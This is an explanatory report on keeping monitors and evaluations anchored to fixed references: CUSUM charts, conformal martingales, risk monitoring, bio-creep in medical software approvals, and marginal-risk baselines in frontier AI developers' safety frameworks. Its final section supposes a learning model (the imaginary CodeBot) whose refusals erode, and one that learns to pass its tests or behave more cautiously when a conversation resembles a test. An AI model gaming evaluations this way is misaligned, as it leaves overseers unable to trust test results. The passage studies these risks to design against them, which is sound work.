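The wider threshold also makes tampering harder to detect. In one set of simulated engines that ran until they failed, recalibration cut the false alarm rate from 9.8% to 3.3%, but also raised the share of healthy readings that an attacker could alter enough to trigger unnecessary maintenance without raising an alarm, from 7.6% to 12.3%.

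## How can a monitor keep a fixed point of comparison?

A fault can start to look normal when the threshold follows the scores or the model trains on them, because recent data gradually replace the record of healthy operation. A fixed reference preserves that record. It can be old scores, true outcomes, an earlier copy of the model or a limit on how far the threshold may move.

### Adding up small deviations

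Quality engineers used control charts long before machine learning. They record scores during a reference period when the process is healthy, and compare later scores with the mean of that period. The CUSUM, or cumulative sum, is a chart for small, lasting shifts. After each score, it computes

new total = max(0, old total + score − reference mean − K)

and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit H. As Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, explain, K is half the smallest shift that the operator wants to catch quickly, and H determines the average time between false alarms.

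Suppose normal scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the operator wants to catch a shift of 1. Then K is 0.5, and H might be 5:

| Score | Score − 0.5 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| 0.2 | −0.3 | 2.6 |
| 1.9 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| 1.7 | 1.2 | 5.2 (alarm) |

None of these scores would exceed 2.33, the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate on single scores. If the scores are independent, this chart raises a false alarm about once every 940 events and detects a shift of 1 after about 10 events. A threshold on single scores with the same false-alarm rate would take about 52 events to detect the same shift.

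The chart also catches the slow fault that Atarmla's self-adjusting threshold followed to 8 standard deviations. Because its reference mean is fixed, the CUSUM would almost certainly raise an alarm before the fault reached 0.5 standard deviations, about 1,000 events after it began.

The main drawback of CUSUM is that it needs a precise baseline. With 100 normal scores, the estimated mean is typically off by 0.1 standard deviations. If it is too low by that amount, false alarms come about every 415 events instead of every 940. The alarm limit, H, also has to suit the length of the monitoring period. A chart that averages one false alarm per 230 steps will raise at least one in about 95% of 700-step periods, so the very high false-alarm rates that Hong found for CUSUM could mean that H was too low.

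Franck and colleagues point out that machine-learning researchers usually replace the reference mean with the average of all observations so far. The reference then moves as new scores arrive. If a fault starts raising scores by 1 after only 20 normal scores, the running average reaches 0.5 after another 20, and the gap between the scores and the average no longer exceeds K. By then the fault has added only about 4 to the total, less than the 5 needed for an alarm.

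### A chart for probability forecasts

A CUSUM can also test whether a model's probabilities still match events. Suppose the model gives an event a probability of 10%, and the operator wants to know quickly if the true odds have doubled from 1:9 to 2:9, which is a probability of 18.2%. The chart of Franck and colleagues adds ln(0.182/0.1) = 0.60 to the total if the event happens and ln(0.818/0.9) = −0.10 if it doesn't. Each amount is the surprise of the outcome under the model's forecast minus its surprise under the doubled odds.

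A computer sets the limit by simulating thousands of outcomes, assuming the forecasts are correct, and finding the level that only a chosen share of the simulated totals exceed. The limit depends on the forecasts but not on the real outcomes, so a run of bad outcomes can't raise it.

Franck and colleagues simulated a chart designed to give one false alarm per 200 steps. With calibrated forecasts, the false alarm came after 205 to 234 steps on average. When they distorted the probabilities, the alarm came after 14 to 43 steps on average. These conditions were favourable because the chart was always set to detect the same distortion they had applied.

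They also trained a network to distinguish vehicles from animals without showing it any aeroplanes or birds. The chart raised no alarm over 8,000 images of familiar kinds, then raised one after 47 images of aeroplanes and birds. But two of four charts with different alternatives failed to detect the change. An operator who doesn't know how calibration might fail would therefore need several charts, each with its own false alarms.

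The method requires the true outcomes, and it can fail to detect that a model has become useless. If a model started giving every event the average probability of 10%, its forecasts would still be calibrated, but they would no longer distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

*Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2020) presents a calibration monitor for medical predictions. The monitor continually updates a curve that relates forecasts to outcomes, and it tests for growing miscalibration in a window whose length adapts to the data. Perfect calibration remains a fixed point of comparison even as the window moves. Franck and colleagues regard the method as limited to logistic regression, a simple statistical model, while Davis and colleagues describe it as suitable for many kinds of models.

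### Betting against "nothing has changed"

When outcomes aren't available, the monitor can test whether new scores still look like the old ones. But repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. If weekly tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one within a year is 93%. A conformal test martingale limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. GLIDE's *Monitors*, the documentation of a software library for evaluating AI systems, explains the underlying mathematics in terms of a gambler's wealth.

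The monitor first converts each new score to its p-value among all scores so far, breaking ties at random. If nothing has changed, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that low p-values will be too common. One possible bet multiplies the wealth by 0.5/√p:

| p-value | Wealth multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 |
| 0.04 | 2.5 |
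| 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 |

The average multiplier over all p-values from 0 to 1 is 1, so the bet is fair as long as nothing has changed. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%. An operator who sets the alarm at 100 can therefore check after every event without raising the chance of a false alarm above 1%.

Even when the bets are fair, the gambler's wealth usually shrinks during normal operation. On a typical path, each normal event multiplies it by e^(−0.19), which leaves about 10^(−84) of the starting amount after 1,000 events. If a fault then begins, the gambler must recover these losses before the alarm can sound. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that the detection delay can grow in proportion to the length of normal operation. In their example, the delay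 is at least about 9% of that length, or some 90,000 events after a million normal ones.

Their solution is to start a new bet at every event and combine the results, so that a bet that begins with the fault carries no earlier losses. If T is the number of normal events and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the scores before and after the change, the delay is approximately

ln T / D

Each faulty event adds about D nats of evidence, and an alarm requires about ln T nats, where T is the number of normal events before the fault. Detection therefore takes about (ln T)/D faulty events. If the scores follow a bell curve and the fault shifts them by 1.2 standard deviations, D is 0.72 nats, and the formula gives about 19 faulty events after a million normal ones. The formula is asymptotic and omits the time needed to learn what the change looks like. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that,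 for late changes, no method with the same false-alarm guarantee can improve on it to first order.

When a monitor may raise occasional false alarms, its detection delay can be expressed in terms of γ, the average number of events between false alarms. The older conformal methods can take on the order of √γ events to detect a change, whereas the new one takes about (ln γ)/D. With γ at 10,000 and D at 0.72, √γ is 100 and (ln γ)/D is about 13.

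### When the reference keeps growing

Restarting the bets doesn't freeze the reference, because the p-values still compare each score with all earlier ones, including faulty ones. *Conformal testing in a binary model situation* (Vovk, 2021) shows how this weakens the evidence, using an example in which an event happens 10% of the time in the first 5,000 observations and 40% of the time in the next 5,000.

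A monitor that compares new observations with a frozen rate of 10% gains an average of 0.31 nats of evidence from each one for as long as the fault lasts. If the monitor tests only whether all observations share the same unknown rate, the evidence per observation starts at 0.31 nats and falls to 0.05 by the end, when the overall rate has reached 25%. Vovk describes the later rate as gradually becoming "the new normal". In Vovk's simulation, this second test gathered 596 nats in total, compared with an expected 1,560 for the frozen rate.

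The total is still far more than any alarm requires, because the monitor had 5,000 normal observations to compare with. With only 20 normal observations, the total would level off at about 4.5 nats on average, however long the fault lasted, just short of the 4.6 needed for an alarm at a wealth of 100. Freezing the reference removes this ceiling, but only if the operator has enough normal data to know that the original rate was 10%.

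Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove an impossibility theorem for the case in which the amount of normal data stays fixed while the faulty data keep growing. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales*, reach a related result from the other side. In their bound on the chance of missing a change, the strength of the evidence depends on

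(normal events × faulty events)/(normal events + faulty events)

which is always less than the smaller of the two numbers. With 500 normal events, it stays below 500 even after a million faulty ones.

Ding and colleagues also show how to lower the alarm limit. A limit of 100 keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 1% for any fair bet, but a particular bet may have a much smaller chance of reaching it. An operator can simulate many runs without a change, record the highest wealth in each and set the limit with the same rank formula as for the conformal quantile. The simulation can use random numbers as p-values, because the p-values of an unchanged system are evenly distributed whatever the scores look like. The lower limit is valid only for a number of events chosen in advance.

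Halving the limit from 100 to 50 reduces the evidence needed by 0.69 nats. If each faulty event provides 0.72 nats, the monitor needs about one fewer event to reach the limit, but if each provides only 0.01 nats, it needs about 70 fewer. Lowering the limit therefore helps most with subtle faults.

### Auditing the outcomes

A change in the scores may be harmless. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, therefore recommend tracking the model's average loss, or "risk", on events whose true outcome is known. The reference is the risk on a labelled data set from before deployment. An alarm goes off when

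lower bound on the current risk > upper bound on the original risk + tolerance

In one simulation, the sampling allowance on the original error rate was about 2.5 percentage points and the tolerance was 5, so if the original data showed 10% errors, the alarm limit would be about 17.5%. The lower bound on the current risk holds at all times simultaneously, so repeated checking doesn't increase the chance of a false alarm.

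Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on a network that classifies handwritten digits. They blurred the images, drew zigzags over them or shifted the digits sideways. Only the shift consistently raised the error rate by more than the tolerated 10 points, although a person would see it as the mildest change. In a test on photographs with three levels of fog, only the thickest fog was consistently harmful.

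The method needs a loss with a known maximum, and raw surprise has none. Surprise grows without limit as the probability assigned to an event approaches zero, so an operator can't tell from a sample without such events how much they would add. The operator could instead use the error rate or the Brier score, which is the squared difference between forecast and outcome and can't exceed 1 for a yes-or-no event.

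When conditions change over time, the method tracks the average risk since deployment, so a long healthy period delays the alarm. Suppose the error rate jumps from 10% to 30% and the limit is 17.5%. The average crosses the limit only once the faulty period is 60% as long as the healthy one. That takes 600 events after a healthy period of 1,000, or 6,000 after one of 10,000. GLIDE recommends averaging only recent batches to restore sensitivity. The original risk and the tolerance stay fixed, so this avoids the drawback of a moving baseline. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes another method, which has a shorter expected delay for changes that raise the loss more.

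True labels are often expensive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few of them with many automatic labels. Suppose an automatic judge marks 12% of 1,500 answers as wrong. On another 100 answers, people find 20 errors and the judge finds 13. The judge underestimates the error rate by about 7 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 12% + 7% = 19%. The correction removes the judge's average bias even if the judge is poor, but a better judge gives a more precise estimate. The method uses earlier data to set how much weight the judge gets.

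Zhang and colleagues tested a language model that answers questions, with 1 true label and 15 automatic ones at each step. They asked harder questions from step 200, and the average risk passed its limit at step 280. The method that combines both kinds of label raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for true labels alone. With GPT-4.1, the strongest of five judges, the alarm came at step 450 on average, about a third less delay after step 280 than with true labels alone.

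In an image test with gradually increasing noise, the risk passed its limit at step 600. The alarm came at about step 760 with both kinds of labels and at step 800 with true labels alone. Schirmer and colleagues' monitor, which uses no labels after deployment, raised no alarm during the test. The standard settings in these experiments allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and allowing a smaller chance would lengthen all the delays.

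An average also hides rare faults. If a fault makes the model wrong on 1% of events, it raises the error rate by at most one percentage point, which is too little to exceed a five-point tolerance. Catching it would require auditing the affected kind of event separately.

### Keeping a frozen copy of the model

A frozen model scores the same events as the current one but never learns from them. Consider the sensor whose readings were all 4 units too high, and whose running-mean model learned to predict the error. A frozen copy would still predict 0 and still flag 92% of the readings. Comparing the scores of the two models also narrows down the cause:

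| Frozen model's surprise | Current model's surprise | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | High | The current model has become worse |
| High | Normal | The world has changed, or a fault has appeared, and the current model has learned it |
| High | High | Something has happened that neither model predicts |
| Normal | Normal | No change, or a fault that neither model can detect |

"High" and "normal" are relative to each model's own baseline. Comparing raw scores across models would be misleading, because a better model gives lower surprise scores on the same data.

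If outcomes are available, the operator can also measure how the frozen model has become wrong. An abstract republished by Physician's Weekly describes a method called calibration regression, which its researchers tested on simulated data modelled on deaths after lung transplants. It fits

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds predicted by the frozen model

As long as the frozen model fits, a is 0 and b is 1. If the odds of death double for every patient, a rises to ln 2, or 0.69. If the model's predictions have become too extreme, b falls below 1. The CUSUM of Franck and colleagues uses these two kinds of distortion as its alternative hypotheses.

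To use a frozen model as a fixed point of comparison, the operator has to keep it running and preserve the input format it needs. The comparison can't reveal a fault that was already present when the operator froze the model, because the model treats that fault as normal.

### Limiting how far the threshold may rise

An operator can let the threshold adapt but forbid it from rising more than an amount B above its first value, q₀. Suppose normal scores consist of noise whose distribution doesn't change, and q₀ gives the target alarm rate α. A lasting fault then adds f to every score. Since the threshold can't exceed q₀ + B,

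chance of an alarm ≥ P(noise + f > q₀ + B) = P(noise > q₀ − (f − B))

If f is larger than B, the last expression is the chance that the noise exceeds a level below q₀. That chance is greater than α if the noise sometimes falls between that level and q₀. The alarm rate then stays above its target until someone repairs the fault or changes the cap.

With Atarmla's settings, q₀ is 1.28 and the target is 10%. The table shows the long-run alarm rates:

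| Size of the fault | No cap | Cap of 1 (minimum rate) | Threshold never moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 10% | 22% |
| 1.2 | 10% | 14% | 47% |
| 2 | 10% | 39% | 76% |
| 3 | 10% | 76% | 96% |

With a cap of 1, a fault of 2 causes about 29 extra alarms per 100 events for as long as it lasts, instead of 40 in total. A slow fault also becomes visible once it exceeds the cap. If it grows by 0.0005 per event, it reaches the cap after 2,000 events, and the alarm rate then rises as the fault grows.

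With a cap, the alarm rate is no longer guaranteed to return to its target, because that guarantee requires a threshold that is free to rise. Faults smaller than B can still be hidden, so B should be as small as the expected harmless drift allows. If a sensor ages by at most 0.0001 standard deviations per event and a technician services it every 10,000 events, a cap of 1 covers the ageing. The cap should also leave room for the threshold's ordinary fluctuations, which have a standard deviation of 0.11 in this example.

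When the model improves, the old cap becomes too loose. If an update lowers all scores by 3, the threshold also settles 3 lower, and a later fault of up to 4 fits under the original cap of 1. The operator should therefore set a new cap after each verified update, although doing so at every release carries its own risk. The derivation also assumes that noise is stable. A harmless drop of 1 in the scores would let a fault of 2 fit under the cap, as in Atarmla's blind set.

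### Do fixed references become outdated?

A monitor that keeps an old reference will eventually flag everything, because the world changes for legitimate reasons. Medical prediction gives good evidence that models need updating. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a study of hospital patients with COVID-19, checked calibration over the most recent 2,000 patients and updated the models when miscalibration exceeded a threshold. The updated models always outperformed their initial versions across the waves of the pandemic. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that frequent recalibration worked better than other updating strategies.

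These results concern the predictive model and don't show that the standard for judging it should also change. In the COVID-19 study, the patients in the window changed, but the monitor still compared predicted survival with actual survival. A hospital can replace its model every month and still use an old copy or a fixed tolerance for error as a reference.

References based on scores are more vulnerable to the objection. A harmless drift of 1 standard deviation makes a threshold fixed at 1.28 flag 39% of events, and operators would soon ignore it. A fixed reference is more useful for prompting a single investigation than for raising an alarm on every event. If an inspection or labelled outcomes show that the change is harmless, the operator can adopt a new reference and record the date and reason. The operator should keep the old reference so that someone can later check the total effect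 of the accepted changes.

### Using a moving and a fixed threshold together

A monitor can use two thresholds. The threshold for alarms on individual events follows recent scores, which keeps the daily number of alarms manageable. The threshold for detecting lasting change stays fixed at a value from a period when the system was verified to be healthy. When the gap between the two becomes too large, the monitor triggers an inspection.

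With Atarmla's settings, a reasonable limit for the gap is 0.55, five times the moving threshold's normal standard deviation. For the fault that grows by 0.0005 per event, the gap reaches this limit after about 1,200 events, when the fault has grown to about 0.6 standard deviations. By then the operator has received just 11 more alarms than expected since the fixed date.

The inspection has to use information from outside the scores. If it finds a fault, the operator can restore the moving threshold to its old value right after the repair, instead of waiting for it to come down. If it finds a harmless change, the operator deliberately moves the fixed threshold. With a cap on the moving threshold, a large fault keeps causing extra alarms even if nobody responds to the inspection request.

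Existing studies test the parts of this design separately. Gibbs and Candès tested a moving threshold on share prices, and Atarmla tested one on simulated faults, but neither paired it with a fixed standard. Franck and colleagues, Podkopaev and Ramdas, and Zhang and colleagues tested fixed standards against staged changes, without a moving threshold for individual alarms. ClinGuard's permitted range for each threshold works like a cap, but Wu and colleagues have tested the system only on historical records. The figures for the gap and the cap come from calculations for independent scores that follow a bell curve. A test of the whole design would need to include slow faults and harmless drifts of equal size, and measure how soon the monitor triggers an inspection and how often the inspection's conclusion is correct.

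## What goes wrong when each version is judged against the one before?

A rule that compares each new version only with the one it replaces can approve every release while performance steadily falls. Suppose a release may be up to 1 percentage point less accurate than its predecessor. A model that starts at 90% can drop to 89%, then to 88%, and reach 80% after ten releases, each of which passed its test. If the operator had compared every release with the original model, using the same tolerance, the release at 88% would have failed.

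A monitor can decline in the same way. The better sensor model from the earlier example has errors with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and at a 1% false-alarm rate it catches 92% of faults of 4 units. Suppose each release may increase the standard deviation by up to 5%, and the operator resets the threshold each time to keep the false-alarm rate at 1%. After ten releases at that limit, the standard deviation is 1.63 units, the threshold has risen from 2.58 to 4.20 units, and the monitor catches only 45% of the faults. No single release lowered the detection rate by more than 5.4 percentage points. Running each new version alongside the previous one measures each drop accurately, but not the total.

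Operators can't simply drop the tolerance. If two versions are equally good, chance alone puts the new one behind in about half of all tests, so a rule without tolerance would reject about half of the harmless updates. A new version may also be slightly worse on one measure and much better on another.

### Bio-creep in medical software

Drug researchers call this problem "bio-creep". A non-inferiority trial shows that a new drug is at most a fixed margin worse than an existing one. If every trial uses the most recently approved drug as its comparator, successive approved drugs can get gradually worse.

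In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the same process for diagnostic software. At the time, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved only "locked" algorithms, which don't change after approval, and had just proposed letting manufacturers update their software under a protocol agreed in advance. The proposal didn't specify how to decide which updates to accept.

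The simulations tracked the software's sensitivity, the share of sick patients it identifies, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update was acceptable if it was no more than 5 points worse on either measure and better on at least one. In the first simulation, every proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, with the measure that got worse alternating each time. Each update was acceptable compared with the version before it, but every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points.

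Feng and colleagues compared six approval policies. The table gives sensitivity, and the results for specificity were very similar:

| Policy | Comparator | Proposals get worse: final | Proposals rise and fall: final | Proposals improve a lot: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | None | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | None | Uninformative | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| "Reset" | Latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
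| "Baseline" | First version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| BAC | Every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| BABR | Every approved version | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

In the first simulation, Reset approved about nine updates and lost about 7 points on both measures through bio-creep. Baseline lost only about 1 point because its comparator stayed fixed.

Comparing every update with the same fixed version has the opposite weakness, as the second simulation showed. The proposed updates improved for fifteen steps, then alternately got worse and better. The first version had a sensitivity of only 69.7%, so once the software had reached about 80%, the Baseline policy could approve a much worse update that still beat the first version. It approved about 42 updates and finished 5 points below the policies that compared updates with more recent versions. An old cap on a threshold becomes too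 loose for the same reason when the model improves.

BAC and BABR avoid both problems by requiring each update to be acceptable compared with *every* version approved so far. Barring test errors, no approved version can then be more than 5 points below the best earlier one on either measure.

### How the two stricter policies control errors

More comparisons usually mean more chances of a wrong decision. Feng and colleagues therefore compare an update with earlier versions in a fixed order, from oldest to newest, and stop at the first failure. An update that is unacceptable next to some earlier version can be approved only if it wrongly passes the first comparison it should fail. The error level of a single test limits the chance of that, however many comparisons follow.

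A second problem is that bad approvals can accumulate over a long sequence of updates. At a 5% error level, 100 bad proposals could produce about five bad approvals. The bad approval count (BAC) policy limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 time steps. Each proposal uses part of this allowance, which becomes available again when the proposal leaves the window. If the developer makes one proposal per step and the policy divides the allowance evenly, each proposal gets an error level of about 1.3%, compared with 5% under Reset and Baseline. With an infinitely long window, the allowance would never become available again, and the policy would eventually be unable to approve anything.

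BABR ("bad approval and benchmark ratios") gives developers a larger allowance if they deliver real progress. An approved version becomes a "benchmark" when it proves better than the previous benchmark, with no tolerance for being slightly worse. Each new benchmark increases the allowance, so two in one window can raise it from 0.2 to 0.6. Feng and colleagues reward benchmarks rather than approvals because a developer could otherwise earn a larger allowance by switching back and forth between two versions that are each acceptable when compared with the other.

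This protection delays improvements. When every proposal was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the run was 75.3% under BAC and 77.1% under Reset, although both policies ended at about 80%. (The paper's text mentions a 4% gap between the final models under BABR and Reset, but its results table shows no such gap.) When the developer just retrained the software on a growing data set, average sensitivity was 92.2% with no testing, 84.0% under Reset, and 82.5% under BAC and BABR. Most of the delay in that case came from testing updates at all, and the stricter error control added little.

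These simulations show that bio-creep can happen but not how often it does. Feng and colleagues designed the first to provoke bio-creep, and Reset did well in the second. They argue that software is more vulnerable to it than drugs are because updates are quick and cheap, and because a developer who sees the test results can adapt the next proposal to them.

The stricter policies also work well only when conditions are fairly stable. In one simulation, conditions changed so much that the better of two versions could later become the worse one. BAC finished at 63.3% sensitivity, compared with 77.3% for software that was never updated. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that BAC and BABR can't control errors indefinitely without losing much of the benefit of updates. They suggest that regulators who want both may need a process that isn't fully automatic. For example, experts could carry out a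 thorough review every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling updates in between.

### The comparator in US medical rules

The FDA now lets manufacturers get approval for future changes through a "predetermined change control plan". According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the plan lists the intended changes, describes how the manufacturer will test each one, sets acceptance criteria in advance and assesses the risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A significant change outside the plan will probably need one.

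Under 510(k), a common route to market, a manufacturer shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. If the predicate has a change control plan, the rules explicitly require the manufacturer to compare the new device with the version that the FDA cleared before any changes were made under the plan. The comparator therefore stays the same however many planned updates the predicate receives.

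The comparator can change later if the manufacturer submits the updated device in a new application and the FDA clears it, because that version can then serve as a predicate. This resembles Feng and colleagues' proposal to allow automatic changes between occasional human reviews. It doesn't rule out creep across a long chain of clearances, since each cleared version can become the starting point for the next. The FDA also doesn't intend to re-examine whether changes made under an authorised plan were adequate, although it does ask for the device's current performance.

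This rule covers applications for new clearances. Between clearances, whether creep is prevented depends on the acceptance criteria in the plan. A criterion such as "sensitivity of at least 85%" sets a fixed minimum, but the minimum set by "no more than 1 point below the current version" can fall with each update. Under the 2024 guidance, manufacturers should also explain how newer test data will supplement or replace older data, so that the tests reflect current patients. This is sensible, but scores from different test sets don't by themselves show whether the software has improved.

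The comparator rule comes from section 515C(c) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The current edition of the guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, issued in August 2025.

### Marginal risk in frontier AI

Developers of the most capable AI models face a similar choice of baseline when they decide whether a model is safe to release. They mostly use tests of dangerous capabilities, not surprise scores, and many judge the results by "marginal risk", the difference between the risk with the new model and the risk in some baseline situation. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several possible baselines, including human performance, the technology of an earlier year, the developer's own previous model and a competitor's model.

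A 2025 paper, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguishes two main types of baseline. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper finds that developers' safety policies don't consistently specify which they use.

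The gap between the pre-AI and post-AI baselines grows with every release. Suppose that without modern AI, a certain kind of attack has a 1% chance of success, and each new model raises that chance by 0.5 percentage points. A developer accepts any model that adds no more than 1 point. With a post-AI baseline, which compares each model with the one before, every release passes, and after ten releases the chance is 6%. With a pre-AI baseline, the third release fails because the total increase has reached 1.5 points.

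Expressing the increase as a percentage of the existing risk would hide even more. The first model raises the chance of success by 50% and the tenth by only 9%, although both add half a percentage point. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts assessments of marginal risk with the practice in mature safety-critical industries, which mostly judge the risk that remains after precautions against set criteria and a stable baseline. It warns that shifting baselines could let absolute risk rise undetected across the AI industry. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) particularly criticizes comparing a new open-weight model, whose parameters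 anyone can download, with the previous open-weight release, calling this a "slippery slope".

### The case for a moving baseline

Unlike a pre-AI baseline, a post-AI baseline shows whether blocking a release would make anyone safer. If people can already download a model that raises the chance of a successful attack from 1% to 6%, an equally capable new model may add nothing. Measured against a pre-AI baseline, the new model would appear to add 5 points of risk, but blocking it would leave the chance at 6%.

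*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) takes this view of open models that only copy capabilities already cheap and accessible elsewhere. It reserves the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* also considers marginal risk usually the better measure where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. Williams and colleagues accept that the reasoning is intuitive, and add that strict safeguards take money and time that a competitor can save by going without them.

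The argument assumes the new model adds nothing, which Williams and colleagues doubt in many cases. A criminal may not know a more dangerous model exists, or may find it hard to run. Two models with different strengths can also be more dangerous together than either alone. Some harms grow with the number of users. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, a second chatbot that gives equally bad advice to different people causes additional harm, even though its marginal capability is zero. The risk of losing control may also add up. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of causing such an event, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%.

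Several releases together can make a difference even when no single one does. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause cancer. Each mine owner can truthfully claim that the worker would have become ill anyway, but some courts would still hold all of them liable.

A moving baseline can also make standards stricter. GAMAB, a principle in European transport regulation named from the French for "globally at least as good", requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. As the state of the art gets safer, the requirement becomes stricter. A developer that compares itself with the least careful competitor has a baseline that gets weaker instead. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because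 a competitor had caused more deaths.

### What the developers' frameworks said

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models:

| Developer | Version | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | Might lower its safeguards if a competitor lacks equivalent ones, because its own added risk "would be small" |
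| OpenAI | April 2025 | Could adjust its safeguards if this "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Could adjust security if a model's capabilities are not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models" |
| Meta | February 2025 | Counts a risk as critical only if the threat "would not occur without this particular model" |
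| Microsoft | February 2025 | Considers uplift "over and above currently available tools and information", including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Considers uplift "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools" |

Several of these formulas don't specify the baseline. Amazon gives internet search as an example of an existing tool, which suggests a pre-AI baseline, but last year's AI models are existing tools too. Meta's test has the same difficulty as the asbestos case. If two developers release equally dangerous models, the threat would occur even if only one of the models existed, so neither counts as critical on a literal reading of the test.

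OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. OpenAI promised to confirm rigorously that the competitor's model was dangerous and poorly protected, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to remain more protective than the competitor. The last promise keeps OpenAI from becoming the least protective developer, but if the least protective developer relaxed its safeguards again, OpenAI could do so too.

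To apply such a clause, a developer needs reliable information about a rival's model, which is hard to get when developers struggle to assess their own. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards in May 2025, it did not yet know whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. Rivals may also keep some safeguards secret, so a developer could underestimate those safeguards and wrongly conclude that it can lower its own.

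Developers have revised their frameworks, so a clause from 2025 may no longer be current policy. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. Anthropic replaced this with a broader clause in October 2024. The first frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind contained no comparison with competitors. Google DeepMind added one in February 2025 and removed part of it in September.

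*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about risk factors and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable. For every model, a developer could report the increase in risk over what people can already obtain, which helps in deciding whether to release that model, and the increase over a pre-AI baseline with a stated date, which shows how much risk all the releases have added.

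A limit on total risk would go further. Banerjee and Raju define risk as expected harm, which is the sum over all outcomes of each outcome's probability times its harm. They propose a "risk budget" with an acceptable limit for each component of an AI system. A new release would not reset this budget. But as Williams and colleagues point out, absolute risk is hard to measure for rare catastrophes, which is one reason developers use comparisons.

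### Systems that learn without a release

All of these comparisons assume that there are separate versions. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what happens without them. Today's large language models generally have fixed weights during use, so evaluators can test the same model that users will receive. A model that kept learning from its users would gradually drift from the version evaluators tested, with no release date to prompt a new test.

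The essay's example is an imaginary programming assistant called CodeBot, which refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. Some users object to its refusals, and many of them are security professionals. If CodeBot learns from user satisfaction, it may learn that people who object usually have a good reason. It may then refuse less and less often, even though nobody has attacked it or decided to change its policy.

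Daily comparisons would miss a gradual decline. Suppose CodeBot refuses 99% of harmful requests when evaluators first test it, and the rate falls by 0.05 points a day. On a set of 1,000 test requests, that is a change of half a request per day. After 180 days, CodeBot complies with 100 of the requests instead of 10. Comparing each result with the original one would reveal the decline much sooner, since CodeBot would already comply with about 30 requests after 40 days.

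Oxford AIGI proposes four possible responses:

- **Drift bounds** would limit how far a model may move from its evaluated state and trigger a new evaluation if it moves further.
- **Update logs** would record what the model learned, so that investigators could later reconstruct how its behaviour changed.
- **Compartmentalisation** would separate the parts of the model that produce safe behaviour from the parts that learn.
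- **Continuous certification** would replace a single approval with constant monitoring by regulators.

The essay describes none of them as fully developed. A drift bound has to measure the distance from the evaluated state, as the proposal specifies, because small daily changes could add up without limit if each were measured only from the previous day's state. The bound also needs a suitable measure of distance. A small change in the weights might affect refusals a great deal and a large one might not affect them at all, so a bound on the weights alone could miss important changes in behavior.

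Frequent testing creates another difficulty, because a model that learns from every interaction could learn to pass its tests without becoming safer. Evaluators could reduce this problem by testing only a copy of the model with learning switched off. The deployed model would then never see the test requests, although it could still learn from ordinary use to behave more cautiously whenever a conversation resembles a test.

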